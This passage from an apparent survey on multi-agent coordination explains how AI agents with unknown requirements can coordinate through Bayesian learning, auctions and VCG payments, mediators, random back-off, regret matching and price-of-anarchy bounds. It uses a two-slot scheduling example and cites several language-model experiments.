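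N-PACE works only if the agents start from the same estimates and know each other's learning rules. Soltanian and Zhang consider this reasonable when a strong prior exists or someone has designed the agents to coordinate. It is less reasonable for agents from rival developers, who would first have to agree on a prior and an algorithm. The paper reports no runs in which the starting estimates differ, so it doesn't show how quickly N-PACE's advantage would disappear.

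### Learning from endless repetition

Agents that meet often enough may not need to start with the same estimates. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, starts with its own beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plays the strategy that maximises its expected payoff. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players eventually predict each other accurately and play something close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

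The main condition is that the players' beliefs contain a "grain of truth". In the two-player version, Kalai and Lehrer define this as each player giving some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other has actually chosen. The players never have to work out each other's payoffs, because an accurate forecast of what the other will do is enough to choose a best reply.

Suppose B follows a fixed rule with no randomness, and A initially gives that rule a probability of only 1%. Even this grain of truth limits how often B can surprise A. The probability that A's initial beliefs gave to the whole sequence of B's moves so far can never fall below 1%, because B's true rule alone contributes that much. But this probability at least halves every time B makes a move that A thought no more than 50% likely. Six halvings bring it to 1.6%, and a seventh would take it below 1%, so B can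 surprise A in this way at most six times, however long they play. The surprises can come late, and the last one could be in round 10,000.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that the grain of truth is hard to obtain, even when players' beliefs cover a wide and varied range of strategies. In many repeated games, if players with such beliefs choose their best strategies, each picks one that its opponent was certain it would not play. Roughly, this is because a good strategy for A has to learn about B and exploit what it learns, which can make it more complicated than any strategy B considered possible. If B considers more strategies, B's own best strategy gets more complicated too, and may then be one that A has not considered.

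*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) partly solves this problem by requiring players to be able to learn only the strategies that it would be optimal to play, rather than every strategy on a list. Norman shows that players can do this in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

In this class of games, at least one agent must be able to commit to an action and, if the other replies sensibly, earn at least as much as a hostile opponent could hold it to. The two-slot example qualifies because an urgent agent that commits to going early earns 4 when the other replies by going late, while a hostile opponent could hold it to 0.8. Rock-paper-scissors does not qualify, because any move a player commits to will lose.

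### Language models that learn as they play

In Kalai and Lehrer's theory, players always choose exact best replies, which language models don't do. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends the theory to agents that act on samples from their beliefs. Such an agent assigns probabilities to a list of strategies the other agent might be using, draws one according to those probabilities, and plays the best reply to it.

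With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most 1 − Σp² this way compared with the best reply to its full beliefs, where each p is the probability it gives to one strategy. This limit equals the chance that two separate draws would differ. An agent that gives one strategy 83% and another 17% could lose up to 0.28, but at 99% and 1% it could lose only 0.02. The randomness therefore matters less as the agent learns. Kang proves that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if the list includes the other agent's true strategy and the evidence eventually rules out every strategy that would call for a different reply.

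Kang then drops the assumption that agents know their own payoffs. Each agent sees everyone's actions but only its own payoffs, with random noise added. It has to learn those payoffs while also learning how the other agent plays. The proof still holds, again provided that the agent's list of candidate payoffs includes the true ones. The agent never infers the other's payoffs, and some learning rules don't model them at all.

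The experiments used five games: the battle of the sexes, the prisoner's dilemma, and three with an economic story. In those three, two shops take turns running promotions, a helper supports someone who may work or shirk, and a seller who can cheat on quality faces a buyer who can walk away. Two copies of one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, played each game for at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of another round after each round from the 200th on. Kang compared three decision rules:

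- **Direct choice:** the model names an action, with its usual step-by-step reasoning switched off.
- **Predict, then act:** the model predicts the other's next move and then replies to it.
- **Sample and plan:** the model names a strategy that the other may be following, and a program simulates possible replies over many rounds and picks the best.

When the agents knew their payoffs, nearly all of them settled into an equilibrium by rounds 190 to 200. The only exceptions were agents using direct choice in the seller's game. This standard is easy to meet, since even mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma counts as a success. Kang then measured whether agents followed a specific cooperative pattern described in the prompt, such as cooperating and punishing a betrayal for three rounds. Sample-and-plan agents followed it at least 99.5% of the time in each of the five games, while agents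 using the other two rules followed it 0% of the time.

Learning their own payoffs from noisy observations made the task harder. These are the rates of following the pattern, averaged over 20 runs:

| Game | Direct choice | Predict, then act | Sample and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Shop promotions | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
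| Helper and recipient | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Seller and buyer | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

The results support the idea that predicting only the next move isn't enough to sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards and punishments. They provide much less evidence about whether agents can discover what a stranger is doing, because the prompt described the cooperative pattern and instructed each agent to expect the other to follow it. The lists of candidate payoffs were also built around the right answer, since each candidate was the true value plus or minus a fixed amount. Both players were copies of one model using the same decision rule, so the experiment left out the differences between agents that cause much of the trouble in other settings. "Zero-shot" in the title means that the models had no special training for these games, not that they coordinated at a first meeting.

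### What watching leaves open

Even unlimited observation may not reveal an agent's requirements, because different requirements can produce the same behaviour. In the two-slot example, an agent whose job pays 8 in the early slot and 2 in the late one would make the same choices as an agent with an urgent job, since only the ratio between the two payoffs affects its decision. Yet the difference can determine who should go first. If A's job pays 4 and 1 and B's pays 8 and 2, the joint payoff is 6 when A goes first and 9 when B does, but A cannot learn this by watching B's choices.

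An agent's circumstances can also hide its requirements. Jain and colleagues simulated a car stuck behind a slower one on a single-lane road, where the car's speed shows only that its driver would like to go at least that fast. Their estimator correctly kept a wide range of possible desired speeds while the car was blocked, and narrowed that range when the road ahead was clear.

An agent that knows it is being observed may also mislead through its actions, just as it can with a false claim of urgency. Suppose A plans to give way on the second day if B went early on the first, and to go early itself otherwise. On the first day a flexible job is worth 1.2 to B in either slot, so B loses nothing by going early, and doing so raises its second-day payoff from 2 to 3. Every flexible B would therefore go early, and seeing B go early would leave A's estimate of the probability that B's job is urgent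 at 0.5.

The signalling method for cars is open to the same abuse. If a car replaced its true number in the extra cost term with a lower one, the other car would use the same calculation to infer that the first was more aggressive than it was, and might then give way. Soltanian and Zhang tested only honest signals.

The other limit is how many times an agent can observe another before it must act. Two cars at an intersection can observe each other many times before either has to commit, but A and B see each other's choices only after making their own. If they never meet again, the update to 0.83 comes too late to help. An agent can partly compensate by observing more than behaviour. Jain and colleagues gave their estimator a camera image of the other car. In one test, trucks were not allowed to turn left, and the estimator used the image to predict that a truck would go straight before it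 had any record of the truck's movements. In another test, the other car's colour showed which way it would go, much like a turn signal. In the runs where that car turned left and arrived first, the image cut the collision rate from 1.57% to zero.

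## Letting a third party collect the requirements

When A and B tell each other about their jobs, each gains by calling every job urgent. A third party that simply asked for the same reports would hear the same lies. But it can also put a price on the answers, and a suitable price makes lying unprofitable. Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that works out such rules. A mechanism turns agents' reports or bids into an allocation and, often, payments, and its designer usually wants telling the truth to be each agent's best choice. (The single coordinator that did better than teams of language-model agents also collected everyone's requests, but it took them at face value.)

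### Auctioning the early slot

Both agents will get a slot, so they compete only for the advantage of going early, which is worth 3 to an urgent job and 1 to a flexible one. Suppose the third party takes a sealed bid from each agent, gives the early slot to the higher bidder, and charges the winner the other agent's bid. A wins ties, and payments are in the same units as payoffs.

Let v be what the early slot is worth to A, and b be B's bid. A gains v − b if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it wants to win whenever b is below v. Bidding v achieves this. A higher bid changes the result only if b is above v, and A then pays more than the slot is worth. For example, a flexible A that bids 3 against an urgent B wins the tie and pays 3 for something worth 1. A lower bid changes the result only if b is below v, and A then misses a slot it could have had at a profit.

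The argument holds whatever B bids, so A doesn't need to know B's job, how likely it is to be urgent, or what B believes about A.

| A's job | B's job | Goes early | Winner pays | Joint payoff before payment | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Urgent | A | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Urgent | Flexible | A | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Flexible | Urgent | B | 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Flexible | Flexible | A | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
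| Average | | | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2 | 2 |

The joint payoff returns to 5.5, the same as when both agents could see both jobs. The tie-break no longer favours A, because the winner of a tie pays exactly what the early slot is worth to it. But payments average 1.5, and if the third party keeps them, the agents are left with 4. They would do better to agree that A always goes first, whatever their jobs, for a joint payoff of 5.

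Giving the winner's payment to the loser would undermine the auction by giving B a reason to bid 2.9 for a flexible job, since an urgent A would have to pay B that amount.

In this example, a simpler rule keeps all payments between the agents. Each agent says "urgent" or "flexible", a coin flip breaks ties, and an agent that says "urgent" pays the other 1. Saying "urgent" raises an agent's chance of going early by one half, whatever the other says. That increase is worth 1.5 to an agent with an urgent job and 0.5 to one with a flexible job, so at a price of 1, each does better by telling the truth. The joint payoff is 5.5, all of which the agents keep. The rule works because there are only two kinds of job, and an agent would pay much more to go early with an urgent job than with a flexible one.

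### The general rule

The slot auction is a small case of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. It works for any number of agents and outcomes:

1. Each agent j reports the value v_j(x) that it places on every possible outcome x.
2. The third party picks the outcome x* with the highest total reported value.
3. Each agent i pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

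p_i = max_x Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x*).

When A's job is urgent and B's is flexible, B would go early and get 3 if A weren't there. With A there, B gets 2, so A pays the difference, 1. B pays nothing, because A would go early with or without B.

Agent i's payoff after paying is its own value for x* plus the total value the other agents report for x*, minus a term that its report can't affect. It therefore does best when the third party picks the outcome with the highest total of i's true value and the others' reported values, which is the outcome the third party picks if i reports truthfully.

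### Whether language models bid truthfully

Bidders still have to recognise that bidding truthfully is in their interest. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran auctions with the same payment rule for three bidders, each with a private value between $0 and $49. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, chosen because they still make mistakes. All four bid too little, by an average of $0.50 to $5.30 depending on the model.

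The most common plan was to bid just under the item's value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but here it only makes the bidder lose auctions worth winning. GPT-4o bid 82–88% of the item's value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

How the auction was presented made a large difference. When the price rose step by step and agents only had to decide whether to stay in, the average shortfall dropped to between $0.10 and $1.20. Telling sealed bidders that their bid determined whether they won, not what they paid, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking them to think about the other bidders increased the error by $0.76, even though one advantage of this auction is that bidders don't need to consider each other. The more capable models that Zhu and colleagues tried already bid almost truthfully, as did the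 language-model bidders in *InfoBid* (2025).

### Buying from an owner

Now suppose A owns the early slot and B can get it only by buying it. A sale raises the joint payoff only if A's job is flexible and B's is urgent. If a third party posted a price of 2, an urgent A wouldn't sell and a flexible B wouldn't buy, so the slot would be sold exactly when a sale raises the joint payoff. The joint payoff is 5.5 again, and no money leaves the pair.

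This success also depends on there being only a few possible values. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller and one buyer who each know only their own value for an object. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere within two overlapping ranges. They proved that no mechanism can then meet all of these conditions:

- honest reporting is an equilibrium,
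- neither side expects to lose by taking part,
- the object is sold whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and
- nobody outside supplies money.

The theorem covers every bargaining procedure, including ones in which nobody reports a value. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a third party could ask both sides for their values and then carry out their equilibrium strategies for them. If either side could gain by lying to the third party, it could also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure, so the original strategies wouldn't have been an equilibrium. Economists call this the revelation principle.

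Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's value. Each side therefore gets the whole gain from the trade, and the third party has to cover the difference between the two payments. If both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this costs 1/6 on average, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

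Without a subsidy, the best rule for this uniform case is to trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The difference d between the values has density 1 − d, so the average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64.

The same integral from 0 to 1 gives the possible gain of 1/6. The best rule therefore captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. It gives up the 44% of worthwhile trades that have the least to gain.

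In a familiar form of haggling, both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value t offers 2t/3 + 1/12. A seller who values the object at 0.5 therefore asks for 0.58, while a buyer who values it at 0.7 offers 0.55. They don't trade, although a sale would have given them a combined gain of 0.2. They lose this gain because the seller asks for more than the object is worth to them and the buyer offers less. Such losses shrink as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

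A third party with its own interests makes matters worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the most profitable rule for a broker who controls all trade between the two. The broker allows a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. That wastes half the possible gains, and the broker takes half of what remains, so the traders end up with a quarter of the total.

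### Sharing a network by bidding

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism can ask for a lot of information. A network manager dividing up the capacity of a link would need to know what every possible amount is worth to every user. In the network allocation game, each user submits only one number, a bid. If user r bids w_r and the capacity is C, the user pays w_r and receives

d_r = C × w_r / Σ_s w_s.

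The price per unit is the sum of the bids divided by the total capacity, C. If users treat this price as fixed, each buys capacity until one more unit is worth the price. No transfer of capacity between users could then raise the total value, so the manager gets the best allocation without knowing what anyone needs.

A large user will notice that its own bid raises the price of everything it buys, and will bid less. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, proved that this can reduce the total value users get by as much as a quarter of the maximum, but no more, as long as each extra unit of capacity is worth no more to a user than the one before. The same limit applies to networks with many links.

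Their worst case has one large user, to whom each unit is worth 1, and a great many small users, to whom each unit is worth 1/2. With a capacity of 1, the best allocation gives everything to the large user, for a total value of 1. The small users' shares are too small to affect the price, so they bid it up to 1/2. The large user stops buying when the value of another unit, multiplied by the share it doesn't have, equals the price:

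1 × (1 − d) = 1/2.

It therefore takes half the capacity and leaves the rest to the small users. The total value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

A user can choose its best bid knowing only the total of the other bids, so this game should suit agents that don't know each other's requirements. But in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), copies of Gemini Pro behaved erratically when they saw only the total, both in this game and in a game about how much to produce. They also tended to assume that the others' values were the same as their own.

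The agents' behaviour otherwise depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round settled on the Nash equilibrium. Agents given a prompt for ten rounds were told that everyone would save money if all the bids fell together, and were advised to bid low, match low bids and punish high ones. With this prompt, two agents that would each have bid 0.5 in equilibrium lowered their bids to 0.1 and 0.2 within a few rounds.

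Yao and colleagues call this cooperation, which it was between the two agents. But the agents' figures imply that capacity was worth the same to both, in which case every way of sharing it has the same total value. Lower bids then only move money from the network manager to the users, much as bid-rigging does in an ordinary auction. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether agents would avoid the loss that Johari and Tsitsiklis found, which arises when users value capacity differently.

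### Mediating the choice of agents

A third party could also step in earlier, when people choose which agents to use. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that this choice is a game, because how well one agent performs depends on which agents it meets. They describe how a mediator could, for example, restrict the options, offer payments, recommend a combination of choices, or control what each side learns.

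A third party can get makers to coordinate by promising payments that it never has to make. The makers of A and B both wanted matching tie-break rules, but each preferred the rule that favoured its own agent. Suppose a third party wants both to adopt "A goes first in a tie". It promises a bonus to any maker that adopts the rule when the other doesn't, set at 1 for A's maker and 2 for B's. If B's maker refuses the rule, A's maker gets 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 by adopting it and 2.25 by refusing. If A's maker refuses, B's maker gets 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 by adopting it and 3.25 by refusing. Each maker also does better by adopting the rule if the other does. Both therefore adopt it, and the third party pays nothing, provided the makers believe it would keep its promise.

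Madmon and Tennenholtz test their argument on data from bargaining between language models. Two people each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them, and the average results of past bargaining serve as payoffs. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium is for one person to choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both people to a set of Gemini models raises the combined payoff by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for those who follow the recommendation, raises it by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original payoff.

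These gains are calculated from the payoff table, and nobody observed people responding to a mediator. To achieve the first improvement, the mediator has to know to leave one older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, off the list. Including it creates a second equilibrium that is worse than having no mediator.

Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss two objections to mediation. First, markets may correct themselves, while a badly designed intervention can do harm. They accept that some settings need no mediator. Second, mediation can leave some participants worse off. In one of their examples, banning a tool raises the combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers one side's from 3.90 to 3.85. They suggest that a mediator could reject any change that leaves someone worse off, although this would limit what it can achieve.

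### Trust and participation

All these mechanisms need a third party that follows its own rules. If A bids 3 for the early slot and B bids 1, the third party could tell A that B had bid 2.9 and keep the extra 1.9. A can't check B's bid because the bids are sealed.

The agents must also be willing to join. If A already goes first by custom, it averages 3.5 and has no reason to accept an auction that leaves it with 2.

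In other cases an agent loses nothing by joining, but also gains nothing if it joins alone. For example, a mediator for the prisoner's dilemma could choose for any player who delegates to it. If both players delegate, it keeps both silent and each gets 3. If only one delegates, it confesses for that player. Delegating can't make a player worse off, since a player who stays out while the other delegates gets at most 1 instead of 3. But if the other player stays out and confesses, delegating gains nothing, so both staying out and confessing is also an equilibrium.

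*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of mediator with six language models in four games where self-interest works against the group. The models proposed mediators, voted on them, and then decided whether to delegate. On a scale where 0 means that everyone acts selfishly and 1 means that everyone cooperates, the average payoff rose from 0.07 without a mediator to 0.70 with one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.86, but GPT-4o scored only 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate. Binding contracts with payments between players averaged 0.80. The players knew each other's payoffs, so the mediator still depended on their choosing to delegate but didn't need information about what they wanted.

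### Requirements that users can't state

A mechanism can make it profitable for agents to report honestly, but it can't ensure that their reports are accurate. Instructions such as a request for a cheap flight before noon don't include payoffs, so the agent has to make up a number before it can bid. The number of values to report grows quickly when requirements interact. If a job could use any combination of 20 time slots, a complete report to a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism would need over a million values. A rising-price auction helps with a single item, because the agent only has to judge whether the item is worth the current price.

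Bids also measure what users can pay, which may differ from what they need. A hospital with a small budget could lose the early slot to a company with a less urgent job.

### What happens to the information afterwards

Truthful bidding is best in a single auction, but A and B may use the same third party again. If A bids 3 today, the third party could set a minimum price of almost 3 tomorrow. An agent that expects this has a reason to bid below its true value today, so the mechanism no longer produces honest bids.

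*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) illustrates the problem with a shopkeeper who meets the same customer on two days. The customer values the product equally on both days, and the shopkeeper knows only that this value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day charges 0.3 that day, then charges 0.6 on the second day if the customer bought and 0.3 otherwise. Customers foresee this, so only those who value the product at 0.6 or more buy on the first day. The shopkeeper earns 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average. A shopkeeper who was known to forget would charge 0.5 each day and earn 0.5 on average.

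Schlegel and Sun propose letting agents commit to forgetting. People can't prove they have forgotten something, but software can come close if it runs in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's owner and lets outsiders verify which program is running. A third party could run its mechanism there, announce the result, and delete the bids.

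*NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies the idea to an inventor who can't safely describe an invention to an investor before being paid. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into the protected environment, where the inventor's agent can disclose everything. According to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the program releases the agreement if the agents reach one, and otherwise deletes the record and releases nothing.

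The hardware isn't perfectly secure. Schlegel and Sun note that attackers have extracted secrets from such environments by measuring timing and patterns of memory use. Forgetting also doesn't help everyone. In the shop example, the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25 when the shopkeeper forgets, because the first-day price is higher.

A mechanism's result can also reveal information that the third party deletes. If A wins the early slot and pays 1, A knows that B bid 1 and therefore that B's job was flexible. Hiding this from A would require A's agent to forget the price it paid.

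## Strategies that need no knowledge of others' requirements

Agents can also coordinate by rules that work whatever the others need. The simplest rule for A and B is that A always takes the early slot and B the late one.

| A's job | B's job | Joint payoff, A always early | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Urgent | 5 | 5 |
| Urgent | Flexible | 6 | 6 |
| Flexible | Urgent | 4 | 6 |
| Flexible | Flexible | 5 | 5 |
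| Average | | 5 | 5.5 |

The rule loses points only in the third row, where A's flexible job goes ahead of B's urgent one. It loses 2 points in a quarter of cases, or half a point on average. When A and B planned with probabilities instead, their joint payoff was 2.8. Each agent's choice depended on its own job, so the other agent couldn't predict the choice without seeing the job.

Neither agent can gain by breaking the rule, because the other slot is always taken. The rule isn't fair, since A averages 3.5 and B 1.5, but agents that meet every day can take turns going first and average 2.5 each.

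With a fixed order, agents don't need to know each other's requirements, but both still have to adopt the same order. If A always goes early while B plays its part of the Bayesian equilibrium, they clash 60% of the time and their joint payoff drops to 2.2. If each agent's software reserves the early slot for its own agent, they get 0 every time.

### Backing off at random

Devices that share a cable or radio channel have a similar problem. Two devices that transmit at once garble each other's data, and neither has information on how urgent the other's data is. In classic Ethernet, the standard for wired office networks, each device waits a random time after a collision before sending again. It picks from two waiting times after the first collision, four after the second, eight after the third, and so on up to a limit.

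Two devices therefore collide again with probability 1/2 on the first retry, 1/4 on the second and 1/8 on the third. The chance that all three retries collide is 1/64, and on average the devices need about 1.6 retries. The doubling matters more when many devices compete, because repeated collisions then spread their attempts over a longer period.

This rule needs no agreed order, and every device can run the same software, because each makes its own random draws.

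A and B could each toss a coin to pick a slot, and toss again after a clash. If a clash only delays them, their joint payoff averages 5, as with the fixed order, and each gets half of that on average. If they get only one attempt, the joint payoff averages 2.5.

Back-off is easy to exploit. An agent that always insists on the early slot gets it as soon as the other agent's coin flip comes up "late". If both insist, they collide forever. The Anthropic agents that tried a crowded queue 30 times a second did the opposite of backing off.

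### Regret matching

Agents that meet repeatedly can also learn from their own payoffs. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by acting differently in the past, with everyone else's actions unchanged. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduces a rule based on regret, called regret matching.

Suppose an agent has just played action j in round t. For each other action k, it computes

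D(j, k) = (1/t) Σ [u(k, others' actions) − u(j, others' actions)],

where u is its own payoff and the sum covers every round so far in which it played j. If D(j, k) is positive, the agent switches to k with probability D(j, k)/μ. Otherwise it doesn't switch to k. The constant μ is large enough that the agent always has some chance of staying put.

Suppose that every day A's job is urgent and B's is flexible, that neither knows the other's job, and that μ is 10. Both start in the early slot.

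| Day | A's slot | B's slot | A's D | Chance that A moves | B's D | Chance that B moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early | Early | 1 | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| 2 | Early | Early | 1 | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| 3 | Early | Late | −0.67 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |

On day 1 both get 0. The late slot would have given A 1 and B 2, so their regrets are 1 and 2. In this run, neither moves until B switches to the late slot on day 3. A then gets 4, when the late slot would have given it 0, so its D becomes (1 + 1 − 4)/3 = −2/3. B gets 2, when the early slot would have given it 0, so its D is also −2/3. Neither now has a reason to move, and both numbers become more negative each day.

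A and B have settled on the better order, worth 6. This was partly luck, but the late slot is worth more to B, which made B twice as likely as A to move during the clash. When exactly one of them moves, it is B 69% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, against 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for A).

Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if every agent uses this rule, the record of play (the share of rounds in which each combination of actions occurred) approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by ignoring a signal that the others follow. Suppose a device draws its signals from the record of play, so that the agents' shared history replaces the traffic light. D(j, k) is then what an agent would gain, on average, by playing k whenever the device suggested j. Once no agent has any regret left, no agent can gain by disobeying the device.

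Each agent needs to know its own payoffs and see what the others did, but it never learns their requirements. The guarantee applies only to long-run averages, and the set of correlated equilibria includes poor outcomes, such as the one where two urgent jobs clash 68% of the time. The guarantee also requires every agent to use the rule. Hart and Mas-Colell give a variant that drives an agent's own regret to zero however the others choose their actions, so an agent can protect itself this way without any agreement.

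### Why learning may not reach a Nash equilibrium

Correlated equilibria are a broader class than Nash equilibria, and the difference matters when agents do not know each other's payoffs. A way of adjusting behaviour is uncoupled if each agent's changes depend on its own payoffs and on everyone's behaviour, but not on the others' payoffs. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled dynamics of a broad, natural kind always lead to a Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one.

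One of its two proofs uses three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose a different action from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses either action with probability 1/2.

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly. In the new equilibrium, player 1 has to shift its odds, say to 51%, while the other two still toss fair coins.
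2. A rule that always leads to equilibrium must therefore let player 1 rest at 51% in the new game.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and it can't use player 3's. So it also rests at 51% in the original game, where it should return to 50%.
4. The same holds for the other two players, so none of them corrects its own drift. The growth rates of small drifts around the equilibrium then add up to zero. They can't all be negative, and some drift never dies out.

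Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest condition for equilibrium was that rational players know their own payoffs and what the others will do. Uncoupled agents have the same information, so it is enough to stay in an equilibrium but not to reach one. Hart and Mas-Colell half-seriously propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which there must be some coordination either in the kind of equilibrium or in the process that leads to it.

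The theorem shows that no uncoupled rule that adjusts smoothly and responds only to the current state can succeed in every game. Some uncoupled rules do reach a Nash equilibrium in particular kinds of games, such as two-player games that have a potential or in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that agents who make some random moves and remember the last two rounds can eventually settle into a Nash equilibrium in which each agent sticks to a single action, if the game has one. For instance, an agent can repeat its action if no agent changed its action between those rounds and its own action was a best reply, and otherwise pick at random.

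That is a blind search, and it slows sharply as the number of agents grows. With 20 agents, two actions each and a single equilibrium, a random draw hits the equilibrium about once in a million rounds. *How long to equilibrium?* (Hart and Mansour, 2010) shows that cleverer methods can't avoid the problem in general. If each agent initially knows only its own payoffs, the number of bits the agents must exchange to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of agents. For a correlated equilibrium, it grows only polynomially.

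So even honest agents in a large group may be unable to reach a Nash equilibrium by communicating. But this is a worst case over all possible games. In the congestion games described earlier, where each agent's payoff depends only on how crowded its machine is, agents who move one at a time can reach one without exchanging payoffs.

### What uncoordinated choices can cost

The price of anarchy measures how bad the outcome can get when agents do not reach the best one. It is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) shows that many upper bounds on this ratio also apply to agents that never reach an equilibrium.

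In an example from Roughgarden's 2016 lecture on the same subject, two drivers make a trip in two legs. Each driver on the busy road incurs a cost of 2 per user on the first leg and 5 per user on the second. A driver can instead take a clear road on one of the legs, at a fixed cost of 5 on the first or 12 on the second. In equilibrium, both drivers take the busy road for both legs, and each incurs a cost of 4 + 10 = 14, for a total of 28. If one took the clear road on the first leg and the other took it on the second, their costs would be 10 and 14, for a total of 24. The price of anarchy is 28/24, or about 1.17.

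Let C(s) be the total cost in an equilibrium s, and C(s\*) the total cost in the best arrangement s\*. In congestion games where each resource costs each of its users ax + b when x agents use it, with a and b not negative, the ratio C(s)/C(s\*) is never above 5/2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias were among the first to prove this, in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*.

1. In equilibrium, no agent would pay less by switching alone to its part of s\*. So C(s) is at most the sum of what the agents would pay if each, separately, made that switch.
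2. Take a resource that x agents use in s and y agents use in s\*. An agent that switched to it would find at most x + 1 users there, including itself. So the y agents would pay at most y[a(x + 1) + b] for it between them.
3. For whole numbers, y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². Adding up over all the resources gives C(s) ≤ (5/3)C(s\*) + (1/3)C(s), and therefore C(s) ≤ (5/2)C(s\*).

Three agents are enough to reach the limit. Suppose each agent owns two machines and can run its job either on both of them or on three machines that belong to the others. Each machine an agent uses adds a penalty equal to the number of agents using that machine. If all the agents use their own machines, each has a penalty of 2, for a total of 6. Now suppose they all use the others' machines, so that one of each agent's machines has two users and the other has one. Each agent then has a penalty of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, for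 a total of 15. An agent that switched alone to its own machines would have a penalty of 3 + 2 = 5, so no agent gains by switching.

Roughgarden's extension works because the proof uses the equilibrium only in step 1, to compare each agent's cost with the cost of one fixed alternative. An agent that learns without regret satisfies the same comparison on average, because in the long run its average cost is no higher than if it had stuck to any single action. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the 5/2 limit holds for the average cost of any group of such learners, even if they use different learning rules, never converge and know nothing of each other's requirements.

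This is perhaps the most useful guarantee for agents that don't share a strategy. It requires a game that stays the same, although *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) extends such limits to auctions and similar games in which the agents' private values change at random every round. The guarantee limits the total but not any one agent's share, and a total two and a half times the minimum is not good coordination. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) adds that an agent may earn less in the long run with one no-regret rule than with another.

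The limit also depends on losses rising gradually with crowding. In the two-slot example, a clash destroys all the value, and the worst equilibrium with two urgent jobs is worth 1.6 out of a possible 5.

### Planning for the worst case

Agents that meet only once have no time to learn. *Robust Game Theory* (Aghassi and Bertsimas, 2006) studies agents that know which requirements are possible but have no probabilities for them. Each agent picks the strategy with the best expected payoff in the worst case, given how the others would act under each possible requirement. In a robust-optimisation equilibrium, every agent does this at once. Such an equilibrium exists whenever the numbers of agents and actions are finite and the possible payoffs are bounded.

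In the two-slot example, an agent might plan for the worse of the other's two possible jobs. A more cautious agent would assume nothing about the other's strategy and prepare for any action the other might take.

| What each agent plans for | Urgent job goes early | Flexible job goes early | Average joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average over the other's jobs | 100% | 20% | 2.8 |
| The worse of the other's jobs | 80% | 40% | 2.6 |
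| The worst the other could do | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |

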